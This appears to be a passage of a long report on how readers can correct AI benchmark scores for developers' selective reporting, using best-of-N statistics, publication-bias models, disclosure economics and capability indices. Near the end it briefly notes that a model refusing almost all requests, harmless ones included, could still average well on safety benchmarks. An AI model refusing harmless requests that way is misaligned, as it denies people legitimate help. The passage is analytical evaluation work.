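Suppose a new model scores 1400 with a standard error of 10 points, and the reader thinks the developer is equally likely to have tested 1, 5, 10, 27 or 50 equally good variants. The expected overstatements are 0, 12, 15, 20 and 22 points, which average 14, so the best estimate is about 1386. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer tested only one variant, and divides the rest equally among the other values, would subtract 9 points instead. The counts from early 2025, when Meta had 27 private variants but several smaller companies had only one, are a reasonable starting point for such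 guesses.

This calculation assumes that the reader had no strong expectation about the score. If 1400 is surprisingly high for that developer, larger values of N become more likely. If the variants differ in true capability, the overstatement is smaller, as in the table above. But the answer changes little with N once N is above about 10, so a rough guess at N is usually good enough.

Sometimes a tester publishes all the results, so readers don't have to guess the unreported ones. The 99.9% that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra was the highest of six scores that ARC Prize listed for the same harness at different effort levels. They average 98.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If effort made no difference, the best of six would exceed the average by about 1.3 points. The actual excess was 1.6, so choosing the best effort level added little more than luck would. The choice of harness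 mattered far more. It made a difference of 37 points, and correcting for luck would not have revealed its effect.

### When the tested model is not the released one

All of these corrections assume that the score belongs to the model people can use. That assumption failed in April 2025, when Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and that it would add the public version to the leaderboard. A few days later, TechCrunch reported that the public version had entered at about 32nd place.

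The experimental model's lead may well have been real. Many voters preferred its answers, and a million more votes would probably have confirmed the lead. But Meta's customers received a different model, and the result was poor evidence of how good that model was. More votes for the experimental model could not have fixed this. The result is evidence of what Meta could achieve by fine-tuning Maverick to please voters, which is of some use in estimating what the underlying system can be made to do.

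The operators have since changed their rules. In their reply to Singh's group, they proposed marking a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. By September 2025, LMArena was marking the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it had enough fresh votes, without specifying how many. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers who wanted a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical. If the two are found to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

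The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. It also omits an earlier provision that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. These changes address luck and the kind of substitution that happened with Maverick. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model, and the policy does not require anyone to publish how many variants they tried. Singh's group had asked for that number to be published and for a ban on withdrawing scores.

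### Estimating the selection from the results themselves

Medicine and economics have an older version of this problem, because journals tend to publish striking results and researchers tend to put disappointing ones in a drawer. Statisticians correct for this with selection models, which estimate how the probability of publication depends on the result. If p(y) is the probability that a result y gets published, then

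frequency of y among published results ∝ p(y) × frequency of y among all results

A reader who knows p, the probability that a result is published, can estimate how many results there were in total by dividing the number published by p. Suppose journals publish every study that finds a significant effect and one in ten of those that don't. If 40 significant and 6 non-significant studies are published, there were probably about 60 non-significant ones. So about 40% of all the studies found a significant effect, compared with 87% of the published ones.

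Publishing the best of N is an extreme form of selection. The developer publishes a score y only if the other N − 1 scores are all lower, so its chance of being published is p(y) = F(y)^(N−1), where F(y) is now the share of the developer's scores that fall below y. With 27 variants, a score at the 99th percentile has a 77% chance of being published, a score at the 95th percentile has a 26% chance, and a median score has a chance of about one in 67 million.

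Readers usually don't know p. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) gives two ways to estimate it. One uses replications that researchers publish whatever the outcome. If publication didn't depend on results, an original study's estimate would be larger than that of an equally precise replication about half the time. If the original estimates are larger much more often, the pattern of differences shows which results were more likely to be published. Using replications of laboratory experiments in economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones.

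Their other method needs many studies with different standard errors, but no replications. Imprecise studies should produce a wide range of results, including many small and negative ones. If the published imprecise studies report mostly large effects, the smaller results have been selectively left out. This works only if true effects are unrelated to precision. It would fail, for example, if researchers ran small studies mainly where they expected large effects.

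Both methods estimate only relative probabilities of publication. They can show that one kind of result is 30 times as likely to be published as another, but not how many results went unpublished. They also need a selection rule that stays roughly the same across studies, and some published examples of the kinds of results that journals are less likely to publish.

AI evaluations rarely meet these conditions. A developer releases a few major models a year, changes its tests between releases, and often omits standard errors. Precision depends largely on the number of questions in a benchmark, and benchmarks with few questions are often the hardest, so scores and precision are related even without selection. Replication is more promising. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond provide such replications, but seven pairs of scores are far too few to estimate how the chance of publication changes with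 the score.

### How much selection can hide

To check a selection model, researchers need a case with a complete record of the results. Drug regulation provides one. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States have to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, including those that never appear in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the published articles.

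| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials in the journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

Selective publication distorted the average benefit of the drugs less than the success rate. Turner's group measured the benefit over placebo in standard deviations of patients' symptom scores. The average was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third. Selection hid most of the failures, but it did not create the effect, because all 12 drugs still did better than placebo when the group pooled the FDA's data for each one.

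Missing trials account for only part of the inflation. For the trials that reached a journal, the FDA's data give an advantage of 0.37. Leaving out the other trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the published trials were analysed and written up raised it further to 0.41. A model that corrects only for missing results would not correct for the second increase, which arose because authors changed results before publishing them. A developer does something similar when it reruns a disappointing test with a more favourable harness and reports only the new score.

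Correcting for selective publication can still work quite well with enough data. Moreno and colleagues (2009) fitted a line to the published antidepressant results, relating each trial's reported benefit to its precision, and extended it to an imaginary trial with no random error. Using only the journal articles, they got an estimate close to the FDA's figure. They had dozens of trials of different sizes, all comparing a drug with placebo on similar measures of depression. A reader can't fit such a line to a single launch-day score for a new AI model.

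## What does an unpublished result tell us?

When a developer releases a model without a score on a well-known test, readers have no number to correct, but the missing score may still be informative. The developer may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this problem with models of sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. These economic models differ on how much readers should count a missing score against a developer.

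### Why silence should reveal the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many apples are in each box. The seller cannot lie on the label but can leave it vague or blank. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty.

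The same argument applies to test scores. Suppose five developers have scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a test, and readers know that all five have a result but not who scored what. If nobody publishes, readers assume each developer scored the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing, which lowers the average of the remaining three to 30. The developer with 50 now gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can work out its score without seeing it. Economists call this process unraveling.

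*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one reported. This version is closer to a launch announcement, which has room for only some of a developer's results.

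Unraveling would let readers treat every missing AI score as a bad one, but it works only if publishing costs nothing, readers can verify what a developer publishes, they know when a result exists, and they draw the right conclusion from silence. Public benchmarks nearly meet the verification requirement, but the other three are harder to meet.

### When readers cannot tell whether a result exists

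Milgrom acknowledged that his proof in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." AI developers cannot prove such a statement. Milgrom suggested studying sellers whose amount of information is uncertain, but left that to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not harm their business. His best-known answer is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. In a similar example in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. When the seller learns that quality is low, he says nothing, and buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. AI tests can also be inconclusive, for instance when a model refuses many of the prompts.

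A simple case shows how much this changes. Let a model's quality be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let q be the probability that the developer has a test result, which reveals the quality exactly. The developer wants readers to think highly of the model, so it publishes results above some threshold x and withholds the rest. Two kinds of developer are then silent:

- a share 1 − q have no result, and their models have an average quality of 1/2;
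- a share qx have a result below x, and their models have an average quality of x/2.

Readers who see no result should estimate the quality as the average over both groups. A developer whose result is exactly x must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so that average must equal x:

[(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx] = x

Multiplying out gives

(q/2)x² + (1 − q)x − (1 − q)/2 = 0

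The solution is x = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q. For q = 0.5, the threshold x is about 0.41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 have no result and about 207, whose average quality is 0.21, are hiding one. The average over all 707 silent developers is 0.41, equal to the threshold.

| Probability that a result exists (q) | Readers' estimate after silence (x) | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
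|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Silence lowers the estimate more when testing is routine, because a smaller share of the silent developers have no result to publish. With no testing, silence would leave the estimate at 0.5. As q approaches 1, the estimate falls to 0, which is the unraveling result. It falls slowly, however, and even when 95% of developers have a result, those with a quality below 0.18 can still hide among the few that have none.

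To use this model, a reader has to estimate q for each missing test. If a developer reported a cheap, popular benchmark for its last three models but not for its new one, it probably ran the test on the new one too. But most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted appeared in only one developer's announcements, so readers learn almost nothing when a rival omits one.

*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) points out that managers may publish a withheld result after investors learn bad news from another source, if the result is better than investors fear. In the example with q = 0.5, a developer with a result of 0.3 stays silent because readers then assume a quality of 0.41. Suppose an independent tester shows that the quality is at most 0.5. The threshold for publishing halves to 0.21, so the developer now gains by publishing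 its 0.3. If the result is older than the tester's report, readers also learn that the developer had been withholding it.

### Results that would trigger safeguards

A developer that wants to avoid safeguards publishes low results for dangerous capabilities and withholds high ones. The same equation applies with the scale reversed. If the probability that a result exists is 80%, the developer withholds results above 0.69, and readers who see no result should estimate the capability at 0.69. A reader who treats a missing result as no evidence would stay at 0.5 and underestimate the danger.

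The model takes q as fixed, but a developer that expects an alarming result can decide not to run the test. Developers without results would then have more capable AI models than average, so silence should worry readers more than the calculation suggests.

A missing result on cybersecurity skill is harder to interpret. If some developers hide weak results to protect sales and others hide strong ones to avoid restrictions, the two effects can cancel out, and the missing result may barely change a reader's estimate. To learn more from it, the reader needs to know which incentive is stronger for that developer.

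### When publishing has a cost that outsiders cannot see

Staff have to check and write up results before publishing them, and the details may help competitors or reveal something dangerous. A fixed publishing cost is enough to stop unraveling in the uniform example. If publishing costs the equivalent of 0.1 in quality, developers withhold results below 0.2, and a silent developer's average quality is 0.1. A developer with a quality of exactly 0.2 is indifferent, because publishing would leave it with 0.1 after the cost, the same as staying silent.

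Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, let the cost vary from firm to firm and assume that only the firm knows it. A firm publishes if

value − cost ≥ value that readers assign to silence

If the cost is always zero, the model gives the unraveling result. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest, the model becomes Dye's, with the infinite cost representing firms that have no result to publish. The cost can also be negative, for example when a firm would be penalized for saying nothing.

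In the general model, as one would expect, higher costs reduce disclosure and greater uncertainty about the firm's value increases it. Less intuitively, a positive cost does not always prevent unraveling. When very bad values are common enough, readers think so poorly of silent firms that even firms with bad news would rather pay to disclose. Rational behaviour can also be consistent with several interpretations of silence. In one example with a fixed cost of 3, readers could value a silent firm at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, and firms' behaviour would make any of these valuations correct. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the highest value is the most plausible, because silent firms have an interest in persuading readers to adopt it. But an outsider who knew every developer's costs might still have to guess how other readers interpret silence.

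Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to forecast their earnings. The average published forecast was 0.21 standard deviations of earnings above what analysts expected, so companies did withhold some bad news. But many also published bad forecasts, which cannot happen in models where every firm withholds anything below a single threshold.

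Judging by the fitted equation, silence is weak evidence of bad news. Companies had published a forecast about 34% of the time when their earnings later matched expectations, 38% when earnings were one standard deviation above expectations, and 30% when they were one below. Silence was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely from the disappointing companies as from the successful ones, which would raise a 50% probability of bad news to 53%. In the model, this is because disclosure costs vary so much, with a standard deviation about six times that of the managers' own expectations, that most silence has little to do with the news.

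That estimate may not apply to AI developers. It relies on companies reporting their actual earnings whether or not they made a forecast, and nothing similar exists for most missing AI scores. It also assumes that the cost of publishing is unrelated to the news. That is false for dangerous capabilities, where the cost comes largely from the safeguards that a high score would trigger. Bertomeu and colleagues show that when they allow for such a link, the data fit a range of costs.

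### Whether people use partial information well

All these models assume that readers reason correctly about what they see and don't see. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this assumption with 330 online participants. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer on their own or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%.

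The experimenters varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. A final group faced nine lemons and saw both the accuracy label and a data quality rating, which together identified the one good system with certainty.

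| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Extra coins per ten decisions from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 67% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 8.0 (not significant) |

A correct answer earned 30 coins, so the labels were worth about 1.2 extra correct answers in ten with three lemons and 0.8 with six. Participants with labels chose better systems to hand decisions to, but did not hand over more decisions. With nine lemons, most of the systems with a high label were bad, and the label helped little.

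Participants were much worse at judging the market as a whole. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was correct. Participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time still used it for only 58% of decisions.

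No seller in this experiment chose what to reveal, so it does not show how people interpret a developer's decision not to publish a result. But Grossman's buyers need accurate beliefs about sellers to infer anything from a blank label, and these participants did not form them even with constant feedback. The participants were mostly unfamiliar with the tasks, so professional analysts may do better. If many readers do not treat a missing score as a bad sign, though, developers lose little by leaving it out, and unraveling does not start.

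### Bounds that need no theory of silence

A reader who trusts none of these models can still calculate how much the hidden results could change the average. In this approach, developed by the economist Charles Manski, the reader first finds the range of answers the data allow without any assumptions about the missing values. The reader then adds assumptions one at a time and sees how much each narrows the range.

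Suppose a developer ran ten tests, each scored from 0% to 100%, and published six with a mean of 80%. The mean of all ten could be anywhere from 48%, if the four unpublished results are all 0%, to 88%, if they are all 100%.

| Assumption about the four hidden results | Mean of all ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 88% |
| They average no better than the published ones | 48% to 80% |
| None is better than the lowest published score, say 70% | 48% to 76% |
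| In addition, none is below 60%, the previous model's lowest score | 72% to 76% |

The assumption that no hidden result beats the lowest published one comes from Milgrom's model of a salesman who reports his best facts first. The 60% floor comes from outside information, and it narrows the range far more than any theory about the developer's motives. For tests of dangerous skills, a reader would reverse the second assumption and assume that the hidden results average at least as high as the published ones, which puts the mean between 80% and 88%.

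With no assumptions about the hidden results, the width of the range is the share of tests that are hidden times the length of the scale, here 40 points. Adding questions to each test would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from missing results, not chance. Calculating the range requires knowing how many tests the developer ran. If the developer had run 20 and published the same six, the mean could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Developers seldom publish the number of tests they ran, so these bounds are most useful when a policy or an earlier report lists the tests in advance.

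### A missing score for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra left out a result that ARC Prize published the same day, which makes it possible to compare each method with the truth. OpenAI printed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, but not Astra's own 62.7% on that harness. A reader who had seen only OpenAI's row would have reached these conclusions about the missing score:

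| Method | Inferred score on the Standard harness |
|---|---|
| Unraveling | 0% |
| Uncertain whether a result exists, q = 95% | 18% |
| Uncertain whether a result exists, q = 50% | 41% |
| Developer prints only its best results | at most 99.9% |
| Worst-case bounds | 0% to 100% |
| Worst-case bounds, if Astra did no worse than Sol | 7.8% to 100% |

A value of q near 95% seems reasonable, because OpenAI's 99.9% matches a figure from ARC Prize's own tests and OpenAI very probably had the other figures too. Yet both unraveling and Dye's model give estimates that are much too low. They assume a developer chooses between publishing a result and saying nothing, but OpenAI had a better result to publish instead. A score of 62.7%, eight times Sol's, would have been good news by itself, so OpenAI had a reason to leave it out only because it was lower than 99.9%.

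The random-cost model gives no figure because nobody has estimated these costs for AI developers. If they vary as much as they seem to for company forecasts, the omission should have lowered a reader's estimate only slightly. Milgrom's version with limited space describes OpenAI's choice best, but its conclusion, though correct, is only that the missing score was no higher than the printed one.

OpenAI had come close to giving an explanation five weeks earlier, when it attributed much of Sol's low score to the official harness. That is a fair reason to prefer the 99.9% as a measure of capability. It does not explain why OpenAI used the Standard harness for Sol in the same row, since by OpenAI's account that harness understated Sol's ability too. A reader who accepted the explanation would assume that the missing score understated capability, but would still have had to look it up at ARC Prize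 to know whether it was 20% or 90%.

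## How can scores from many incomplete sources be combined into one estimate?

An AI model that does well on most hard tests would probably do well on another, so its known scores help researchers estimate a missing one. They can calculate this estimate with a latent-variable model, which treats capability as an unobserved (latent) quantity that affects the score on every test and can be estimated from the known scores. The same calculation can combine results from developers, leaderboards and independent testers, but the estimate can be badly wrong if those sources have different biases.

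### Comparing models that took different tests

Item response theory makes it possible to compare candidates who answered different questions. In its two-parameter form,

probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a higher discrimination makes that chance rise more steeply with ability.

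Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Chatbot Arena's ratings use a curve of the same shape, with a rival model in place of the benchmark.

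The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that a benchmark with a thousand equally hard questions has a steep curve and can be used to detect small differences between models, but only models whose ability is close to that difficulty. If the difficulty varies widely, the curve is shallow and the benchmark covers a wider range of models less precisely.

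Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy one and scores 73%, and model B takes only the hard one and scores 50%. Nobody can compare A and B until a third model, X, takes both tests. Say X scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, X's capability is 2, since σ(2) = 0.88. The hard benchmark's difficulty must then be 3, since σ(2 − 3) = 0.27. That puts A's capability at 1 and B's at 3, so B is much more capable despite its lower score.

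### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, and two members were from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Some of the scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used consistent settings, and the rest came from outside sources whose settings varied. The team left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

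To fit the formula, a program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates when there is little data.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves α(C − D) unchanged, as does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues resolved this by setting the slope of one benchmark, a commonsense language test called WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. This choice doesn't affect which model is ahead, and it leaves 253 numbers to estimate.

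On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. In one set of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an index value of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

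An index value means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues compared their estimates with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. The best fit was

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

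If the result is in minutes, the formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, so capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

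This is encouraging, because the time horizons were not among the 1,324 scores. But newer models tend to do better on both measures, and any two quantities that rise over time will be correlated. A harder test would be to predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon.

### Developers' scores in the index

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might cherry-pick the evaluations they report, and that relying on these alone could bias the index. So it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Epoch argues that these scores reduce the effect of cherry-picking because they are "reported regardless of outcome".

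Epoch took scores from developers' reports mainly for older benchmarks, which it added to cover a wider range of difficulty. This limits the direct effect of biased scores on estimates for the newest models, but a biased score can also affect estimates for other companies' models. In the earlier example, suppose X's developer reported 95% on the easy benchmark instead of 88%. X's estimated capability would be 2.9, and the estimates of the hard benchmark's difficulty and B's capability would both rise to 3.9, although nobody had exaggerated B's score.

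Unbiased scores reduce the bias but do not remove it, because the formula has no term for who reported a score. If half of a model's equally weighted scores come from its developer and overstate its capability by 3 points, the index will be about 1.5 points too high. Epoch records the source of each score, so it could add such a term.

Independent testing does not correct for a developer training a model to do well on particular benchmarks, because the model will score too high whoever runs the test. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are more aggressively optimized for benchmarks than proprietary ones. The true gap between open and proprietary models may therefore be larger than the gap in their index scores.

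Ho and colleagues looked for such tuning and for selective reporting by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks they had not. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, or about 3 points on the public scale. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the true effect could be zero. It could also be larger than 3 points, because the team counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it, which may hide part of the difference.

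### A bias term for each source

A bias term can be added to the formula:

score = σ(α(C + β − D))

where β is the number of points by which a source overstates the model's capability. If only the developer has tested a model, the scores cannot separate β from C. Unlike the choice of scale, this ambiguity can change which model is ahead. The solution is to set β to zero for sources that publish whatever the outcome, and to make sure that some models have scores from both kinds of source.

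The bias can vary a lot from one model to the next. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch believes different test settings explain the gap. In its later comparison of eight models, the average gap was only about a point. A reader therefore needs to estimate both the average of β and how much it varies between models.

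Suppose an independent test puts a model at 150 on the index, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The developer's own results imply 156, with a test error of 2. From past releases, the reader believes that this developer overstates capability by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the expected bias from the developer's result, which gives 153.
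2. Add the variances of the test error and the bias, 2² + 4² = 20, which gives the corrected result a standard deviation of about 4.5.
3. Average 150 and 153, weighting each by one over its variance. The weights are 1/16 for the independent test and 1/20 for the developer.

The combined estimate is 151.3. Its variance is one over the sum of the weights, which gives a standard deviation of 3.0. A reader who ignored the bias would give the developer's 156 a weight of 1/4, four times that of the independent test, and get 154.8 with a standard deviation of 1.8. That estimate is 3.5 points higher and appears much more precise. According to Epoch AI, the best models have been improving by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about three months of progress.

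The two results differ by 6 points, more than the reader expected, so the reader also raises the estimate of the developer's bias for this release from 3 points to 4.3.

More reports from the same developer reduce only the test error. If the developer publishes n results that average 156, the variance of their corrected average is 16 + 4/n, which never falls below 16. The table shows the combined estimate, with its standard deviation after the ± sign.

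| Reports from the developer | With a bias term | Ignoring bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151.3 ± 3.0 | 154.8 ± 1.8 |
| 4 | 151.5 ± 2.9 | 155.6 ± 1.0 |
| 100 | 151.5 ± 2.8 | 156.0 ± 0.2 |

With a hundred reports, a reader who ignores the bias would be almost certain of a figure that is probably several points too high. A second independent test that also gave 150 would improve the estimate more than any number of developer reports. Combining it with the first test and a single developer report would give an estimate of 150.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4.

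Independent testers can be biased too, usually because they elicit less of a model's capability. If the reader expects the independent test to be 2 points too low, with a standard deviation of 3, the estimate in the original example becomes 152.6 ± 3.3. Independent tests that use the same faulty benchmark share its errors, so adding more of them would improve the estimate less than the calculation suggests.

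#### Where the bias estimate comes from

Readers can estimate a developer's average bias from models that both the developer and an independent tester have scored. With the figures above, the difference between the two scores varies by about 6 points from model to model (the square root of 16 + 4 + 16). Averaging 36 differences would give the average bias to within about 1 point. Few developers have released that many major models, so readers would have to pool data from several developers and assume that their biases are similar. Even a perfect estimate of the average would leave the 4-point variation between releases, which only an independent test of the new model can reduce.

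Such a test can be short. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They chose questions one at a time, each with a difficulty close to the current estimate of the language model's ability, because answers to those questions are the most informative. On three of the benchmarks, ten questions chosen this way estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. A shorter test also keeps any faults of the full benchmark.

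#### Bias and real differences between developers

Differences between sources may reflect real differences in capability as well as bias. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Information about who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores that matters for the ranking, more than the model's architecture did. The leaderboard ran every test itself, so contributors could not have inflated their scores by choosing a favourable harness. Some may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, but others may have built better models. A bias term fitted without anchor measurements would mix these two effects.

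### When poor scores are missing

Fitting the formula only to published scores is safe if the reasons for the gaps are unrelated to the missing scores, for example when an independent tester skips a benchmark because it is expensive to run. The estimates go wrong when developers withhold scores because the scores are low.

Suppose a model's true capability is 150, and its results on ten benchmarks imply capabilities that scatter around 150 with a standard deviation of 4. If the developer publishes only the best five, they will average about 153. They will also vary less than the full set, so the standard error calculated from them will be only about 1.1 points, and the estimate will be almost three standard errors too high.

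Withheld scores can also make honest developers look worse. If most developers publish a score on a benchmark only when their model does unusually well, the benchmark will seem easier than it is. A developer that publishes an ordinary score will then appear to have a weaker model than it does.

Compiling the data involves a related selection. When a model had scores from several test settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. That score may come closest to the model's capability, but it is also partly due to luck.

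Of the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 181 had missing results. Kearns dropped them after finding no relationship between the gaps and the models' size, release date or overall performance. This was reasonable because the leaderboard made results public and permanent once someone had submitted a model. In launch announcements, by contrast, developers can leave results out. Kearns also points to survivorship bias, since companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The formula cannot correct for this because unreleased models have no public scores.

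The index could be corrected for selective reporting by adding a selection model like those used in medicine, but this requires some outside evidence about the unpublished results. A simpler method is to recalculate the index using only sources that publish every result. The new estimates would be less precise, but a large change would suggest that selective reporting or some other bias was affecting the original index.

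### When one number stands for several skills

A single capability score works best if a model that is better at one task is usually better at others. Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a geography test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern.

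Such differences make selective reporting more effective. If a model's level is 158 in programming and 148 in understanding images, an index that weights the two equally would put it at 153. If the developer published only programming scores, the index would put the model at 158, even if every score were accurate and involved no luck.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Separate indices are more useful for judging capability thresholds, which concern particular skills. But each uses fewer scores, and Epoch calculates one from as few as two benchmarks.

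An overall average can combine tests that reward opposite behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between scores. On the eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also refused more on SORRY-Bench, but they tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused nearly everything could therefore get a good average despite being almost useless.

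#### How many skills are there?

The number of skills that researchers find depends partly on their assumptions. Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found that one factor explained 72% of the shared variation and rose with model size. He argues that this factor is a proxy for size and not a genuine capability.

His alternative lets model size influence several capabilities and assumes an S-shaped relationship between capability and scores. It produced two large factors, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one explaining 14%. Assuming the S-shaped relationship without using model size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor seems to have come mostly from treating scores as straight-line functions of capability. The new factors also rose with model size, as one would expect if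 larger models are more capable.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with separate scores for four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of humans as test-takers. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale cannot rank people and models correctly on both. However, estimating more skills requires more data, which AI evaluations often lack.

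Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills. The runs produced the same four skills only after the team assumed that human experts do at least as well as less skilled people on every skill, and that a new model probably improves on its predecessor in the same family.

The assumption about model families is reasonable for filling gaps, but it is a problem for a reader who wants to know whether a developer's new model is better. When the new model has few scores, the estimate will show an improvement partly because the analysis assumed one. For the skill measured by older question-answering tests, no leading model had taken any of the eight benchmarks that best define it, so the estimates for those models came mainly from the assumptions. The team left that skill out of its forecasts for this reason.

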